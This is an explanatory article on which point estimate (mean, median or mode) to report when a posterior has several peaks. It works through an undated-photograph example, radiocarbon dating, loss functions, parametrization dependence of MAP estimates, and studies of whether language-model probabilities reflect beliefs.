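# Which point estimate an AI system should report when its posterior has several modes

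## What does it mean to give one answer when several are plausible?

A point estimate is a single answer that stands in for a range of possible ones. AI systems often give them, such as a year for an old picture or a diagnosis for a scan. When the evidence points to one value, every sensible way of choosing an estimate gives about the same answer. The choice matters more when the evidence supports two or more answers that are far apart, because their average can be implausible and the most probable answer can still be more likely wrong than right.

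### Posterior, estimate and loss

Suppose a question has a true answer y, which nobody knows, and some evidence x bears on it. The posterior, written p(y | x), is the set of probabilities that a system assigns to the possible answers after seeing the evidence. In Bayesian statistics it comes from Bayes' theorem:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

An answer's posterior probability is the probability it had beforehand (the prior) multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that answer is true, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the answers sum to 1.

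*Point estimates*, a page of course notes from the University of British Columbia, gives the example of a bag holding three coins. Coin 0 has two heads, coin 1 is an ordinary coin, and coin 2 has two tails. Someone draws a coin without looking, flips it twice and gets tails both times. The probability of that result is 0 with coin 0, 1/4 with coin 1 and 1 with coin 2. All three coins were equally likely to be drawn, so their posterior probabilities are 0, 1/5 and 4/5.

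A point estimate replaces those three probabilities with one number. The posterior mean weights each coin's number by its probability, which gives 1 × 1/5 + 2 × 4/5 = 1.8. The posterior mode, also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is the number with the highest probability, here 2. The bag has no coin numbered 1.8, so the mean is useless to someone who has to name the coin. But it is the right estimate for someone betting on the next flip, because half of it, 0.9, is the probability of another tail.

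What the number is for therefore has to enter the calculation, and it enters as a loss function. L(a, y) is a rule that says how bad it is to report a when the truth is y. Since y is unknown, the best anyone can do is to weigh each possible loss by its probability, which gives the expected loss of reporting a:

expected loss of a = Σ L(a, y) p(y | x), summed over every possible y

For a continuous quantity, the expected loss is an integral instead of a sum. The Bayes estimate is the answer with the smallest expected loss. If the loss is 1 for naming the wrong coin and 0 for naming the right one, then "coin 2" has an expected loss of 1/5 and "coin 1" has 4/5, so coin 2 is the Bayes estimate. A different loss function can give a different Bayes estimate from the same posterior.

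### The undated photograph

Someone shows an AI system an undated photograph and asks how old the print is. The system cannot tell whether the print is an original or a later copy. It gives probability 0.4 to a reprint, in which case the age follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 1. It gives probability 0.6 to an original, with a mean of 50 years and a standard deviation of 6. Writing N(y; m, s) for the normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the posterior is

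p(y | x) = 0.4 N(y; 10, 1) + 0.6 N(y; 50, 6)

This curve has two peaks, or modes. (The term is unrelated to "multimodal" models, which handle images as well as text.) A reprint is almost certainly between 8 and 12 years old, and an original between 38 and 62. The peak at 10 is about four times as tall as the peak at 50 because its probability is concentrated in a few years, but the broader peak at 50 holds more of the total probability. The chance that the print is between 14 and 30 years old is only roughly 1 in 3,700. The form has one box for the age, so the question is which number to enter.

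*Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (Paplhám and Franc, 2025) describes such a system, which dates film stills from the faces in them. It identifies the actors, estimates how old each one looks and adds that age to the actor's known year of birth. Where an identity is uncertain, the system sums over the candidates, weighting each by its probability, just as the photograph's posterior sums over "reprint" and "original". This gives a posterior over years, but the system reports only the median, the year with half the probability on either side. Paplhám and Franc score that year by its distance from the true one. Two far-apart peaks are probably uncommon in their data, since using only the most probable set of identities did almost as well as the full sum.

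In radiocarbon dating, a laboratory measures a radiocarbon age and converts it to a calendar age with a calibration curve. Because the curve has wiggles and flat stretches, one radiocarbon age can match several calendar ages. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) gives the example of samples with measured ages of around 2,140 radiocarbon years. They could come from a short period about 2,300 calendar years ago, from any interval between 2,200 and 2,000 years ago, or from some combination of these, and we can't tell which from the measurements alone.

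Many users still want one date. Michczyński (2007), in *Is It Possible to Find a Good Point Estimate*, simulated samples of known age, one every 20 years back to 14,000 years ago, and compared the usual summaries with the true ages. The mode was exactly right in 47.5% of cases and within 35 years in 73%. The mean was within 35 years in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on measurement precision. But the mode also produced some of the largest errors. Michczyński concluded that no point estimate is very good and that users should present the whole curve, using the mode only if they must give a single date.

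Even that result seems to overstate how well the mode performs. The simulation started from the radiocarbon age that corresponds exactly to the true calendar age, with no random measurement error added, so the true age always sat at or near the top of a peak. Real measurements contain random error, which can move the peaks away from the true age.

Single numbers also get into the data that systems learn from. Museum catalogues are full of entries such as "circa 1400", and Schneider and Bell (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*, observe that earlier dating systems often collapsed approximate ranges into exact labels. Their system reports a median year and an interval meant to contain the date 80% of the time. It still trains on midpoints, so it converts "circa 1400" to the range 1380 to 1420 and then uses the midpoint, 1400.

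### Numbers and names

A system can average two ages, whether or not the result is sensible, but many other kinds of answer can't be averaged at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, imagine asking a model a hundred times who directed *Fight Club* and getting David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. These answers have no mean, and because they have no order they have no median either, so the mode is the only one of the usual summaries that the system can report.

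Some answers written as numbers are only labels, so averaging them is meaningless. If the right bus is either the 10 or the 50, taking the 30 is not a compromise. Ordered categories such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe" have a median, but they have no mean unless someone first decides how far apart they are. Sentences, such as two translations of the same text, can't be averaged either, but we can measure how similar they are, and a loss function can use that similarity to give partial credit.

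### Where several peaks come from

The photograph has one true age, and the posterior has two peaks because the system doesn't know what it is. A manufacturer's stamp on the back might rule one out. Until then, reporting an age near 50 carries a 40% risk of being decades off, since at most one peak is right. The useful responses are to express the doubt or look for more evidence.

Now suppose the system is asked to "Name someone in this picture", and it recognises all four people shown. It may spread its probability evenly over the four names. This looks like even greater uncertainty, but all four answers are correct, so any of them will do. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes the general case, in which a model can have learned the answer and still produce several valid responses, sometimes only because there are several good ways to phrase it. A warning that the chosen name has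 "a 25% chance" of being right would be false, because 25% is the chance that the system chooses that name.

An ambiguous question can also produce several peaks, even when the system knows every relevant fact. "How old is this photograph?" may refer to the age of the print or to the time since the picture was taken, and for a reprint those can differ by forty years. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of when *The Office* ended, which has one answer for the British series and another for the American. More evidence about television will not resolve the ambiguity, so the system should ask which version the person means or give both dates with labels. Where one reading is much more likely, a single answer may be fine. Nahum and colleagues point out that a question about the face on "the ten-dollar bill" usually concerns the American one,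 though Canada and Australia also have ten-dollar notes.

The same split of probability can call for a hedge, a free choice or a question back to the user, and the split alone isn't enough to tell which. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers trained a model on artificial questions with two possible answers. For some questions they drew the answer at random once and then kept it fixed, so that there was a fact to learn. For the rest they drew a new answer every time the question came up. On one example of each kind, the model at first gave the two answers about equal probability. When the researchers then put a supposed answer in the prompt, the model adopted it, right or wrong, for the question with a fixed answer, but kept its even split for the question whose answer varied.

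That model's task was easy because every question carried a marker of its type, which ordinary questions lack. Nahum and colleagues tested methods for detecting ambiguity on three collections of questions. Their best method scored about 63, where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100. It lists the possible readings of a question without answering them, and it beat methods that compare answers, which scored about 61. One reason is that answers can hide ambiguity. For example, a model with information about only one version of *The Office* may give the same date for both.

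### In what sense a language model has a posterior

The photo-dating system of Paplhám and Franc computes its posterior explicitly. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. The model's answer distribution gives each final answer the total probability of all replies that reach it, whatever their wording or reasoning. This distribution looks like p(y | x), and people write it that way.

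A translation model learns the probabilities of target sentences given a source sentence directly from examples, without applying Bayes' theorem. Eikema and Aziz (2020) point out in a footnote to *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the model has no prior over target sentences which the source sentence then updates. Researchers still speak of "maximum a posteriori" decoding, and Eikema and Aziz keep the term as a convention. The model has a learned predictive distribution over texts, and treating it as a set of degrees of belief about the world requires an extra assumption.

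Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, give reasons to distrust that assumption. People seldom write that a banana is yellow, so language models lean towards describing bananas as green. Text also records what people believe, true or not, so a model that reproduced the spread of opinion in one American survey would assert in a tenth of its replies that the Earth is flat. Their third reason applies even to a model with perfect knowledge. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the task is to call the next toss, a model will be right most often if it always calls heads. It then gives the text "heads" a probability of 1, although the probability of the coin landing heads is still 0.6. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should have the model state it in its answer. They concede that such statements are often poorly calibrated, meaning that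 they do not match how often the model is right.

Keeling and Street raise a more basic objection. Token probabilities attach to pieces of text, whereas beliefs attach to propositions, and it is unclear how to infer beliefs from token probabilities. Counting how often a model repeats an answer does not solve the problem, because the count depends partly on temperature, a setting the user can change to make the output more or less varied. They judged it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, though the evidence was inconclusive.

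The evidence has improved since 2024, mostly for the strongest models and for probabilities that a model gives when prompted. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found across five model families that larger and more capable pre-trained models come closer to updating as the theorem requires. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number can account for what a model does with a case. They used 500 cases from each of three fields, including kidney disease screening and the hidden-role game Werewolf, and gave each model 16 prompts per case. Some prompts called for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one degree of belief per case from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly about 80% to 95% of the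 time for highly capable models, compared with 50% by chance, and much less often for weaker models. But each case involved a question with only two possible answers, and a model's beliefs might be less consistent when spread over a century of possible dates.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports a test closer to the photograph example, where the posterior is a sum over a hidden fact, reprint or original. A coherent system should give the same probability whether someone asks for it directly or asks for the parts and adds them up. LawZero's proposed Scientist AI would train for this consistency, with the Bayesian posterior as its target. Potash gave seven current models records from which they had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source is careful. Direct answers differed from the model's own sums by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude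 Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were clearly less consistent, and asking again in different words did not fix this. Coherence is also a weaker property than accuracy. In log-odds, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the true probability as from its own sums.

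## Why do different losses select the mean, the median or the mode?

The Bayes estimate depends on the loss, which ideally would reflect how serious each error is in the application. But Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, point out that experts often find this hard to specify, so most analyses use a few standard losses. For an estimate a and a true value y, squared loss is (a − y)², absolute loss is |a − y|, and zero-one loss is 0 if a = y and 1 otherwise.

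### Squared loss gives the mean

Write m for the posterior mean. Adding and subtracting m inside the square gives

(a − y)² = (a − m)² + 2(a − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average each term over the posterior. The first contains no y, so it stays as it is. The middle term disappears, because m − y averages to zero when m is the mean. The last term averages to the variance of the posterior. What remains is

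expected squared loss of a = (a − m)² + variance

Expected squared loss is the variance plus the squared distance between the report a and the mean m. The variance is the same whatever the system reports, so the loss is smallest when a = m. In the example of the three coins, the mean is 1.8 and the variance is 0.16, so reporting "2" has an expected squared loss of 0.16 + 0.2² = 0.20.

The formula for expected squared loss uses only the posterior's mean and variance. The photograph's posterior has a mean of 34 years and a variance of 406, a standard deviation of about 20 years. A bell curve with the same mean and variance would give any report the same expected squared loss as the real posterior does. The most probable age under that curve would be 34, but under the real posterior an age near 50 is about 35 times as likely as one near 34.

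### Absolute loss gives the median

For absolute loss, consider what happens when the report a moves up by a tiny step h. If the true value is below a, the error grows by h. If it is above a, the error shrinks by h. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

P(y < a) − P(y > a)

As Mana (2016), in *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics*, derives by calculus, the minimum is where this rate is zero, with half the probability on each side. That is the definition of the median. Below it, moving up reduces the loss, and above it, moving up increases the loss. If a stretch with no probability at all separates the two halves, every value in that stretch is a median and all of them do equally well. (If errors in one direction cost more, the best report is another quantile, with some other share of the probability below it.)

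In the gap between the photograph's two modes, about 40% of the probability lies below the estimate and 60% above, so raising the estimate by a year lowers the expected loss by about 0.2 years. The loss keeps falling until half the probability lies below the estimate, which requires another 10%. That is a sixth of the 60% assigned to the original, whose distribution is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 6. A sixth of that distribution lies below 44.2, so the median is 44.2 years.

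The median does not depend on how far away the other peak is. If reprints were typically 20 years old instead of 10, the mean would rise from 34 to 38, but the median would not change.

### Zero-one loss gives the mode

With a list of separate possible answers, the expected zero-one loss is the total probability of all the answers other than the one reported:

expected zero-one loss of a = 1 − p(a | x)

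Expected zero-one loss is smallest for the most probable answer, which is the mode. The proof uses no arithmetic on the answers, so it applies to names of film directors as well as to numbers of coins. Zero-one loss also ignores the distance between answers, so a near miss gets no credit.

Zero-one loss has to be adjusted for a continuous quantity, because the probability of hitting the exact value is zero and every report would have a loss of 1. The usual remedy is to assign no loss to a report within some tolerance c of the truth. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) gives the best report under this loss as the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability. As c shrinks towards zero, this midpoint normally approaches the highest peak of the density, although the mode of a continuous quantity has its own difficulties.

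### The photograph under each loss

The table compares four possible reports for the photograph. The last is the centre of the broader, heavier peak.

| Report | Expected squared loss | Expected absolute loss (years) | Chance of being within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, the highest point of the density | 982 | 24.3 | 38% |
| 34, the mean | 406 | 19.2 | 0.5% |
| 44.2, the median | 510 | 17.8 | 10% |
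| 50, the centre of the heavier peak | 662 | 18.9 | 16% |

The formula gives the squared loss for each report. For a report of 10, it is (10 − 34)² + 406 = 982. Most of the 406 comes from not knowing which peak is right, since the separation of the peaks contributes 384 and the spread within them contributes 22.

A different estimate does best in each column, and those estimates do poorly by the other standards. The mean has by far the smallest squared loss, but it will almost never be within two years of the truth. A report of 10 is the most likely to be nearly exact, but it has the largest expected error. The median has the smallest absolute loss, but it beats a report of 50 by only about a year, and 50 has a better chance of being close.

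A report of 50 is not the best in any column, but it is a natural choice for someone who decides in two stages. They would first choose between "reprint" and "original" under zero-one loss, picking "original" because it has probability 0.6, and then report the average age of an original. Zero-one loss can therefore lead to a report of 10 or 50, depending on whether it is applied to the age or to the kind of print.

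Readers can check the general results numerically, as Joyce did for a patient's risk score in *Loss, Risk and Point Summaries of Posterior Distributions*. He simulated 2,000 draws from a posterior with two peaks, divided the scale into a hundred bins and computed the expected loss of reporting each bin under each loss function. The expected losses were lowest at the mode, the median and the mean, apart from small rounding errors from the bins. Joyce did this because a clinical model that supplies the whole posterior lets its users choose the decision rule deliberately, whereas a model that outputs only "yes" or "no" has the rule built in.

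### Why one symmetric peak hides the choice

If a posterior is symmetric around some value, that value is the mean, because the deviations on the two sides cancel, and also the median, because half the probability lies on each side. If the posterior has only one peak, the mode is there too, because a peak anywhere else would have a mirror image. Gneiting cites a theorem by the economist Clive Granger that extends this agreement well beyond the three standard losses. In essence, for a posterior of this shape, the centre minimises the expected value of any loss that depends only on the size of the error and never falls as the error grows, so there is no need to specify which of these losses applies.

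The mean, median and mode differ when a peak is lopsided. In one of Mana's exercises, numbers are drawn uniformly between zero and an unknown upper limit. If there are ten numbers and the largest is 100, then under a standard prior the mode for the limit is 100, the median about 107 and the mean about 111. Statisticians might disagree about which to report, but all three are at or slightly above the largest number seen.

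When the distribution has a longer tail, the choice of loss can change which forecaster scores best. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price by three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the true distribution and always reported its mean, an "optimist" always said 5, and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. Reporting the median instead of the mean would have lowered the statistician's absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a single forecast should say in advance how they will score it or which summary they want.

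The choice of estimate matters even more when the posterior has several peaks, because the candidate answers can imply different accounts of what happened. In the photograph example, a report of 10 years implies that the print is a copy, a report of 50 implies that it is an original, and a report of 34 fits neither account. In the exercise with the unknown limit, a reader who received the mean while expecting the mode would be off by about a tenth. With the photograph, the same misunderstanding could make the reader wrong about what the object is.

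The best report can also depend on the scale on which a system measures its errors. If the system applies squared loss to the logarithm of the age, which makes sense when being wrong by a factor of two is equally bad for a young print and an old one, its best report is about 26 years instead of 34. Absolute loss gives 44.2 years on either scale, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the ages and so leaves the same age as the median. Sosa and colleagues list this stability as an advantage of the median over the mean.

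### When a loss favours the gap

Whether to report a value between two modes depends on how fast the loss grows with the error. Suppose the truth is either 10 or 50, with even odds. Under squared loss, reporting 30 has an expected loss of 400, and reporting either 10 or 50 has an expected loss of 800. Under absolute loss, every report from 10 to 50 has the same expected loss, 20. If the loss is the square root of the error, each additional unit of error matters less than the one before. Reporting 30 then has an expected loss of about 4.5, compared with about 3.2 for reporting 10 or 50. An intermediate value is therefore better when large errors are disproportionately bad, while one of the two possible values is better when a large error is little worse than a moderate one.

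Another version of Granger's theorem generalises part of this. It replaces the requirement of a single peak with the requirement that the loss be convex, meaning that each further unit of error adds at least as much loss as the last. The expected loss for any symmetric posterior is then smallest at the centre, even if the centre lies in a gap between two peaks. Squared and absolute loss are both convex.

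Like the mean, the median can be an implausible estimate. Backhoff-Veraguas, Fontbona and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Learning with Wasserstein Barycenters*, give an example in which a model depends on an unknown number only through its square. If the data indicate that the square is about 9, the number could be near 3 or near −3. With a prior symmetric around 0, the two peaks are equally large, and both the mean and the median are 0. Of all the values between the peaks, 0 fits the data worst, because its square is furthest from 9.

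When two peaks are of unequal weight, the median usually lies within the heavier one, but a small change in the probabilities can send it across the gap. Here is how the photograph's median and mean respond as the probability of a reprint rises:

| Probability of a reprint | Median age (years) | Mean age (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 44.2 | 34.0 |
| 0.49 | 37.6 | 30.4 |
| 0.50 | 15.7 | 30.0 |
| 0.51 | 12.1 | 29.6 |

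Between 0.49 and 0.51 the median drops by more than 25 years, and at exactly 0.50 it is in the gap. The mean drops by less than one year over the same range, but it stays in the gap throughout. Near an even split, inconsistencies as small as those Potash measured in the best models, under two percentage points, would be enough to move a reported median by two decades.

### Answers that are not numbers

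Names and sentences have no mean, but they can still have a Bayes estimate. Given any measure d(a, y) of how far an answer a is from the truth y, the estimate is

the answer a with the smallest Σ d(a, y) p(y | x)

*Bayesian Global Fréchet Regression via Weak Conditional Expectations* (2026) describes how to generalise squared loss to objects that may have no average of their own. The squared distance between two such objects is a number, so it can be averaged. The method averages the squared distance from each candidate to the possible truths and selects the candidate with the smallest average, which is called a Fréchet mean. Minimising the average plain distance instead gives a Fréchet median. For real numbers with the usual distance, the Fréchet mean is the ordinary mean, as *Robust Local Fréchet Regression* (2026) notes.

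The general form is the only sensible one even for some numbers, such as compass bearings. Suppose the camera that took the photograph was pointing at a bearing of either 350° or 10°, with equal probability. The arithmetic average is 180°, due south, although both candidates are almost due north. The Fréchet mean uses distance around the circle and is 0°, which is 10° from each candidate.

For text, one simple distance is the number of positions where the letters differ. Suppose the system reads a faded name on the back of the print as "Lily" with probability 0.35, "Jane" with 0.30, "Jana" with 0.20 and "June" with 0.15. Zero-one loss selects "Lily". But "Lily" differs from the other three names in all four positions, so its expected number of wrong letters is 0.65 × 4 = 2.6. "Jane" has four wrong letters if the name is Lily and one if it is Jana or June, so its expected number is 0.35 ×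 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.75. "Jane" is therefore the better choice for searching an index that tolerates misspellings, though "Lily" is better for addressing a letter.

Biologists face this choice when they align two genetic sequences, because there may be very many possible alignments and even the best may have a tiny probability. *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics* contrasts an estimator that gives credit only for a perfect match with the "centroid" estimator, which takes account of all the candidate solutions and minimises the expected number of positions where the answer differs from the truth. The paper argues that the field does not usually judge predictions by a plain count of differences, and proposes a family of estimators that can weight missed features and false ones differently.

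Partial credit can also favor an answer that has no chance of being correct, as squared loss does when the mean falls in a gap between modes. If the faded name is "Nora", "Mara" or "Mona", each with probability 1/3, choosing the most common letter in each position produces "Mora". That has one wrong letter whichever name is right, while each real candidate has an expected 1.33 wrong letters. Restricting the permitted answers to the real candidates solves this, but the best answer then depends on the restriction as well as the loss. For the photograph, squared loss picks 34 if any age is permitted, but 50 if only 10 and 50 are.

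Average distance is only one way to judge how well an answer represents the rest. For sequence alignment, *Measuring Global Credibility with Application to Local Sequence Alignment* proposes choosing the answer that needs the smallest radius around it to contain a given share of the posterior. For the photograph, a share of 50% gives a report of 50, with a radius of about 8 years. With a share of 95%, the radius has to reach both peaks, so the report moves to about 33, in the gap between them, and the radius grows to about 25 years.

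The same question arises when the answer is itself a probability curve. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues compare ways of combining several candidate curves into one. If the distance between two curves is based on the sum of the squared differences in their heights, the best single curve is the weighted average of the heights. For the photograph, that average is the posterior with its two peaks. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move sideways to turn one curve into the other, because the result can keep the form of the original models (two normal curves give another normal curve) and is less spread out. These properties are faults when the two curves stand for rival facts. Combining the reprint and original curves in this way, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and squared distance, gives a single normal curve with a mean of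 34 and a standard deviation of 4. It puts 68% of its probability between 30 and 38 years, a range to which the posterior gives just over 1%.

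## Is the mode a well-defined and learnable answer?

When the possible answers are separate, the mode is the most likely one. In the bag of coins, for example, it is coin 2, which has probability 4/5. But the age of a print is continuous, so any exact age has probability zero. The posterior gives each age only a density, which is a probability per year, and the mode is the age where that density is highest. To turn a density into a probability, someone has to choose the width of a range of ages.

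### How close is close enough?

Under zero-one loss with a tolerance, the best report for the photograph depends on the tolerance. A report of 10 is more likely than a report of 50 to be within 2 years of the truth, but 50 is more likely to be within 10 years, with a 54% chance compared with 40%. The best report switches from 10 to 50 at a tolerance of about 5.8 years. A collector who needs the year and a cataloguer who needs only the rough period should therefore get different answers from the same posterior.

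The usual solution is to let the tolerance shrink to zero and treat the MAP estimate as the limit of the best reports. Bassett and Deride (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, trace this claim through several standard texts and show that it is false in general. Their counterexample is a posterior with a sharp peak of height 1 at zero and a flat-topped block at each positive integer n, about 1/2ⁿ wide and 1 − 1/2ⁿ high. The blocks get narrower and taller as n grows but never reach a height of 1, so the mode is 0.

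An interval 1/16 wide holds only 5.2% of the probability when centred on zero, because the density drops steeply on both sides of the peak. It holds 5.8% when centred on the block at 4, which is flat on top and about as wide as the interval. A narrower interval loses less probability to the drop around zero, but a block farther out is taller than the one at 4 and still wide enough to fill the interval. As the tolerance shrinks, the best report therefore moves towards infinity and never approaches the mode.

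Bassett and Deride also give a condition that restores the claim. For some height, the region where the density exceeds that height must be bounded and have nonzero width. The counterexample violates this because, for any height below 1, it has blocks taller than that height arbitrarily far out. Every posterior with a single peak meets the condition, and so does the photograph's, whose density is above 0.1 only between about 9 and 11 years. Without the condition, a weaker result still holds if the peak has a finite height. The MAP estimate is then a limit of *nearly* optimal reports, but reports with nearly equal losses can be very far apart.

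The condition is mild, so few practical posteriors will break it. A more common problem is that real tolerances are not close to zero. For someone content with an age within six years, the best report is about 50, so the limit of 10 doesn't matter.

### Years or logarithms of years

Suppose the system works with the logarithm of the age. Its beliefs don't change, and a reprint still has probability 0.4. But equal steps on a logarithmic scale are equal percentage changes in age, and 1% of the age is a tenth of a year at 10 and half a year at 50. Converting the density to the new scale therefore multiplies it by the age. In years, the peak at 10 is four times as tall as the peak at 50. The conversion multiplies the peak at 50 by a factor five times as large, so that peak becomes about a quarter taller than the other. The MAP estimate moves from 10 years to about 50.

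Switching to logarithms moves the mode from one account of the photograph to the other, but it leaves the median where it was and moves the mean only within the gap. Switching from years to months would not move the mode this way, because it stretches every part of the scale equally.

*Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) calls this dependence very unnatural, since there is typically no good reason to prefer one way of writing a quantity to another. Backhoff-Veraguas and colleagues show how arbitrary it can be with a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally plausible. The density is flat, so every value is a mode. If the analyst works with the square root of the chance instead, the mode is a coin that always lands heads, and another harmless-looking transformation makes it a coin that never lands heads.

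Jermyn (2005) explains in *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* that maximising a density finds the tiny cell most likely to contain the truth, not, as people assume, the most probable point. The coordinates determine how big the cells are. His example is a bell-shaped density in the plane, proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)). In x and y coordinates, the density is highest at the centre. In polar coordinates (distance from the centre and direction), it is highest at a distance of about 0.71, equally in every direction.

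Jermyn's remedy is to choose a distance between possible truths that doesn't depend on the coordinates, and to express the density per unit of volume under that distance. He derives the distance from the statistical model, so that two values are far apart if they predict very different data. He applies the same remedy to the mean, which also depends on the coordinates. Jermyn points out that none of this is necessary when the application dictates the loss. The problem arises when people use a generic loss because they don't know the real one.

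*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) gives a more practical reply. It treats the dependence on units as a subtle issue that disappears once someone divides the quantity into meaningful steps, since separate answers have ordinary probabilities. This does remove the dependence on units, but the mode then depends on the choice of steps. If the form requires the age to the nearest ten years, "10" is the most probable answer, with 40% against 36% for "50". If it has the boxes 0–10, 10–20 and so on, the reprint's 40% splits evenly between two boxes, and 40–50 and 50–60 tie for first place with 27% each.

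In some fields the application does suggest a scale. Gneiting reports that Henderson, Jones and Stare proposed counting a prediction of a patient's survival time as accurate if it is within a factor of two. A prediction of 2 months would then be accurate if the patient dies after 1 to 4 months. This is a tolerance on the logarithm of the survival time. By that rule, a report of 50 for the photograph has a 60% chance of being right and a report of 10 has a 40% chance. Even with a tolerance of only a factor of 1.1, the report of 50 is more likely to be right, by 34% to 26%.

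The same dependence affects the training of neural networks, because minimising a standard loss with a penalty on large parameters amounts to finding the parameters' MAP estimate. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) shows that one can rewrite any model so that any chosen setting of the parameters becomes the mode, and that the most probable parameters do not generally produce the most probable function from inputs to outputs. Looking for the most probable function directly removes the dependence on how the parameters are written, but in neural networks it can lead to degenerate solutions with infinite density. Qiu and colleagues therefore tried a workable approximation. It tended to give better-calibrated confidence, but ordinary MAP training was often about as accurate, despite depending on how the parameters are written.

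### Height and mass

A peak's height is a poor guide to how much probability the peak holds. In the photograph example, the distribution of ages for an original is six times as wide as the one for a reprint, so the reprint's peak is taller whenever the probability of a reprint is above 1/7. A system that was 85% sure it had an original would still have its highest density at the reprint's peak, 10 years.

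Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, met this problem in physics. Someone who searches a wide range of masses for a new particle will find many peaks in the posterior, most of them produced by noise, and some will be tall by chance. As an alternative to MAP they propose the maximum posterior mass estimator, which reports the top of the peak that holds the most probability. The procedure is to find every local peak, estimate its width from how sharply the density curves at the top, and compute

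mass of a peak ≈ height × (2π)^(M/2) × √(det Σ)

Here M is the number of unknown quantities and Σ is the peak's covariance matrix, which describes its spread. With one unknown, the formula reduces to the peak's height times 2.507 times its standard deviation. For the photograph, it gives 0.160 × 2.507 × 1 = 0.40 for the peak at 10 and 0.0399 × 2.507 × 6 = 0.60 for the peak at 50, so the estimate is 50. In Bayer and Seljak's illustration, the MAP estimate is in a narrow peak with 10% of the probability rather than a broad one with 90%.

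Changing the units doesn't change the mass of a well-separated peak and only slightly moves its top, so this estimator avoids most of the trouble with logarithms. But the formula assumes that the peaks are roughly normal, that they barely overlap, and that each corresponds to one hypothesis. If a studio's records showed that it made originals only 45 and 55 years ago, the original's mass of 0.6 might split into two narrow peaks of 0.3 each. The reprint's peak would then be the heaviest, even though the print is still more likely to be an original.

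### A peak that almost no draw resembles

When an answer has many parts, the highest point can be unlike nearly everything the distribution produces. Take a list of d independent numbers, each from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The density is highest when all of them are zero. But there is far more room at a distance from that point than close to it, and the probability of being at distance r is proportional to

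r^(d−1) × exp(−r²/2)

The first factor grows with the distance and the second shrinks. Their product is largest at r = √(d − 1), and nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell around that distance. *SunBURST* (2026) gives the shell's radius as 3 with 10 numbers, about 10 with 100 and 31.6 with 1,000, while its thickness stays at about 0.7. With 100 numbers, the chance that a draw falls within half the usual distance of the peak is less than one in a trillion.

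The mode can also be unrepresentative when the possible answers are discrete. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but almost every sequence that actually occurs has about 60. Each of those sequences is less probable than all heads, but there are so many of them that together they account for almost all the probability. The most probable text under a language model can be just as unrepresentative.

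*Bayesian inference* (2024) states that in high dimensions the mode is likely to be very atypical, whether the distribution describes data or unknown parameters. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) describes a search for the pictures to which image generators assign the highest density, which found blurry images and unnatural cartoons even though the training data contained no cartoons. *StressDream* (2026) notes that for the random noise in video generators, the all-zero vector has the highest density, but a sampler will almost never produce it.

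An atypical answer can still be a good estimate. In the example with 100 normal numbers, the mean, like the mode, is the list of zeros. Reporting it has an expected squared loss of 100, compared with 200 for reporting a typical draw. The zeros are therefore the better estimate of the truth, though a very poor example of a typical draw. The right choice depends on which of these the user wants, and someone who asks for a picture or a paragraph usually wants an example.

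### Can a system learn the mode from outcomes?

Unlike in the discussion so far, a system in training cannot inspect the posterior. It sees many cases, each with a single outcome, and adjusts its reports to lower the average loss. It can learn to report a particular summary this way only if the summary is elicitable, meaning that there is a loss function whose expected value, under every distribution considered, is smallest exactly when the report equals the summary. The mean is elicitable because squared loss has this property, and the median because absolute loss does.

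If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable summary, any mixture of them must have that value too. The variance doesn't meet this condition. Certainty that the age is 10 and certainty that it is 50 both have a variance of zero, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 400. The mode meets it, since two distributions that peak at the same place still peak there when mixed. Gneiting wrote in 2010 that he did not know whether the mode was elicitable, and Heinrich (2014) proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* that it isn't, even though it meets the mixture condition.

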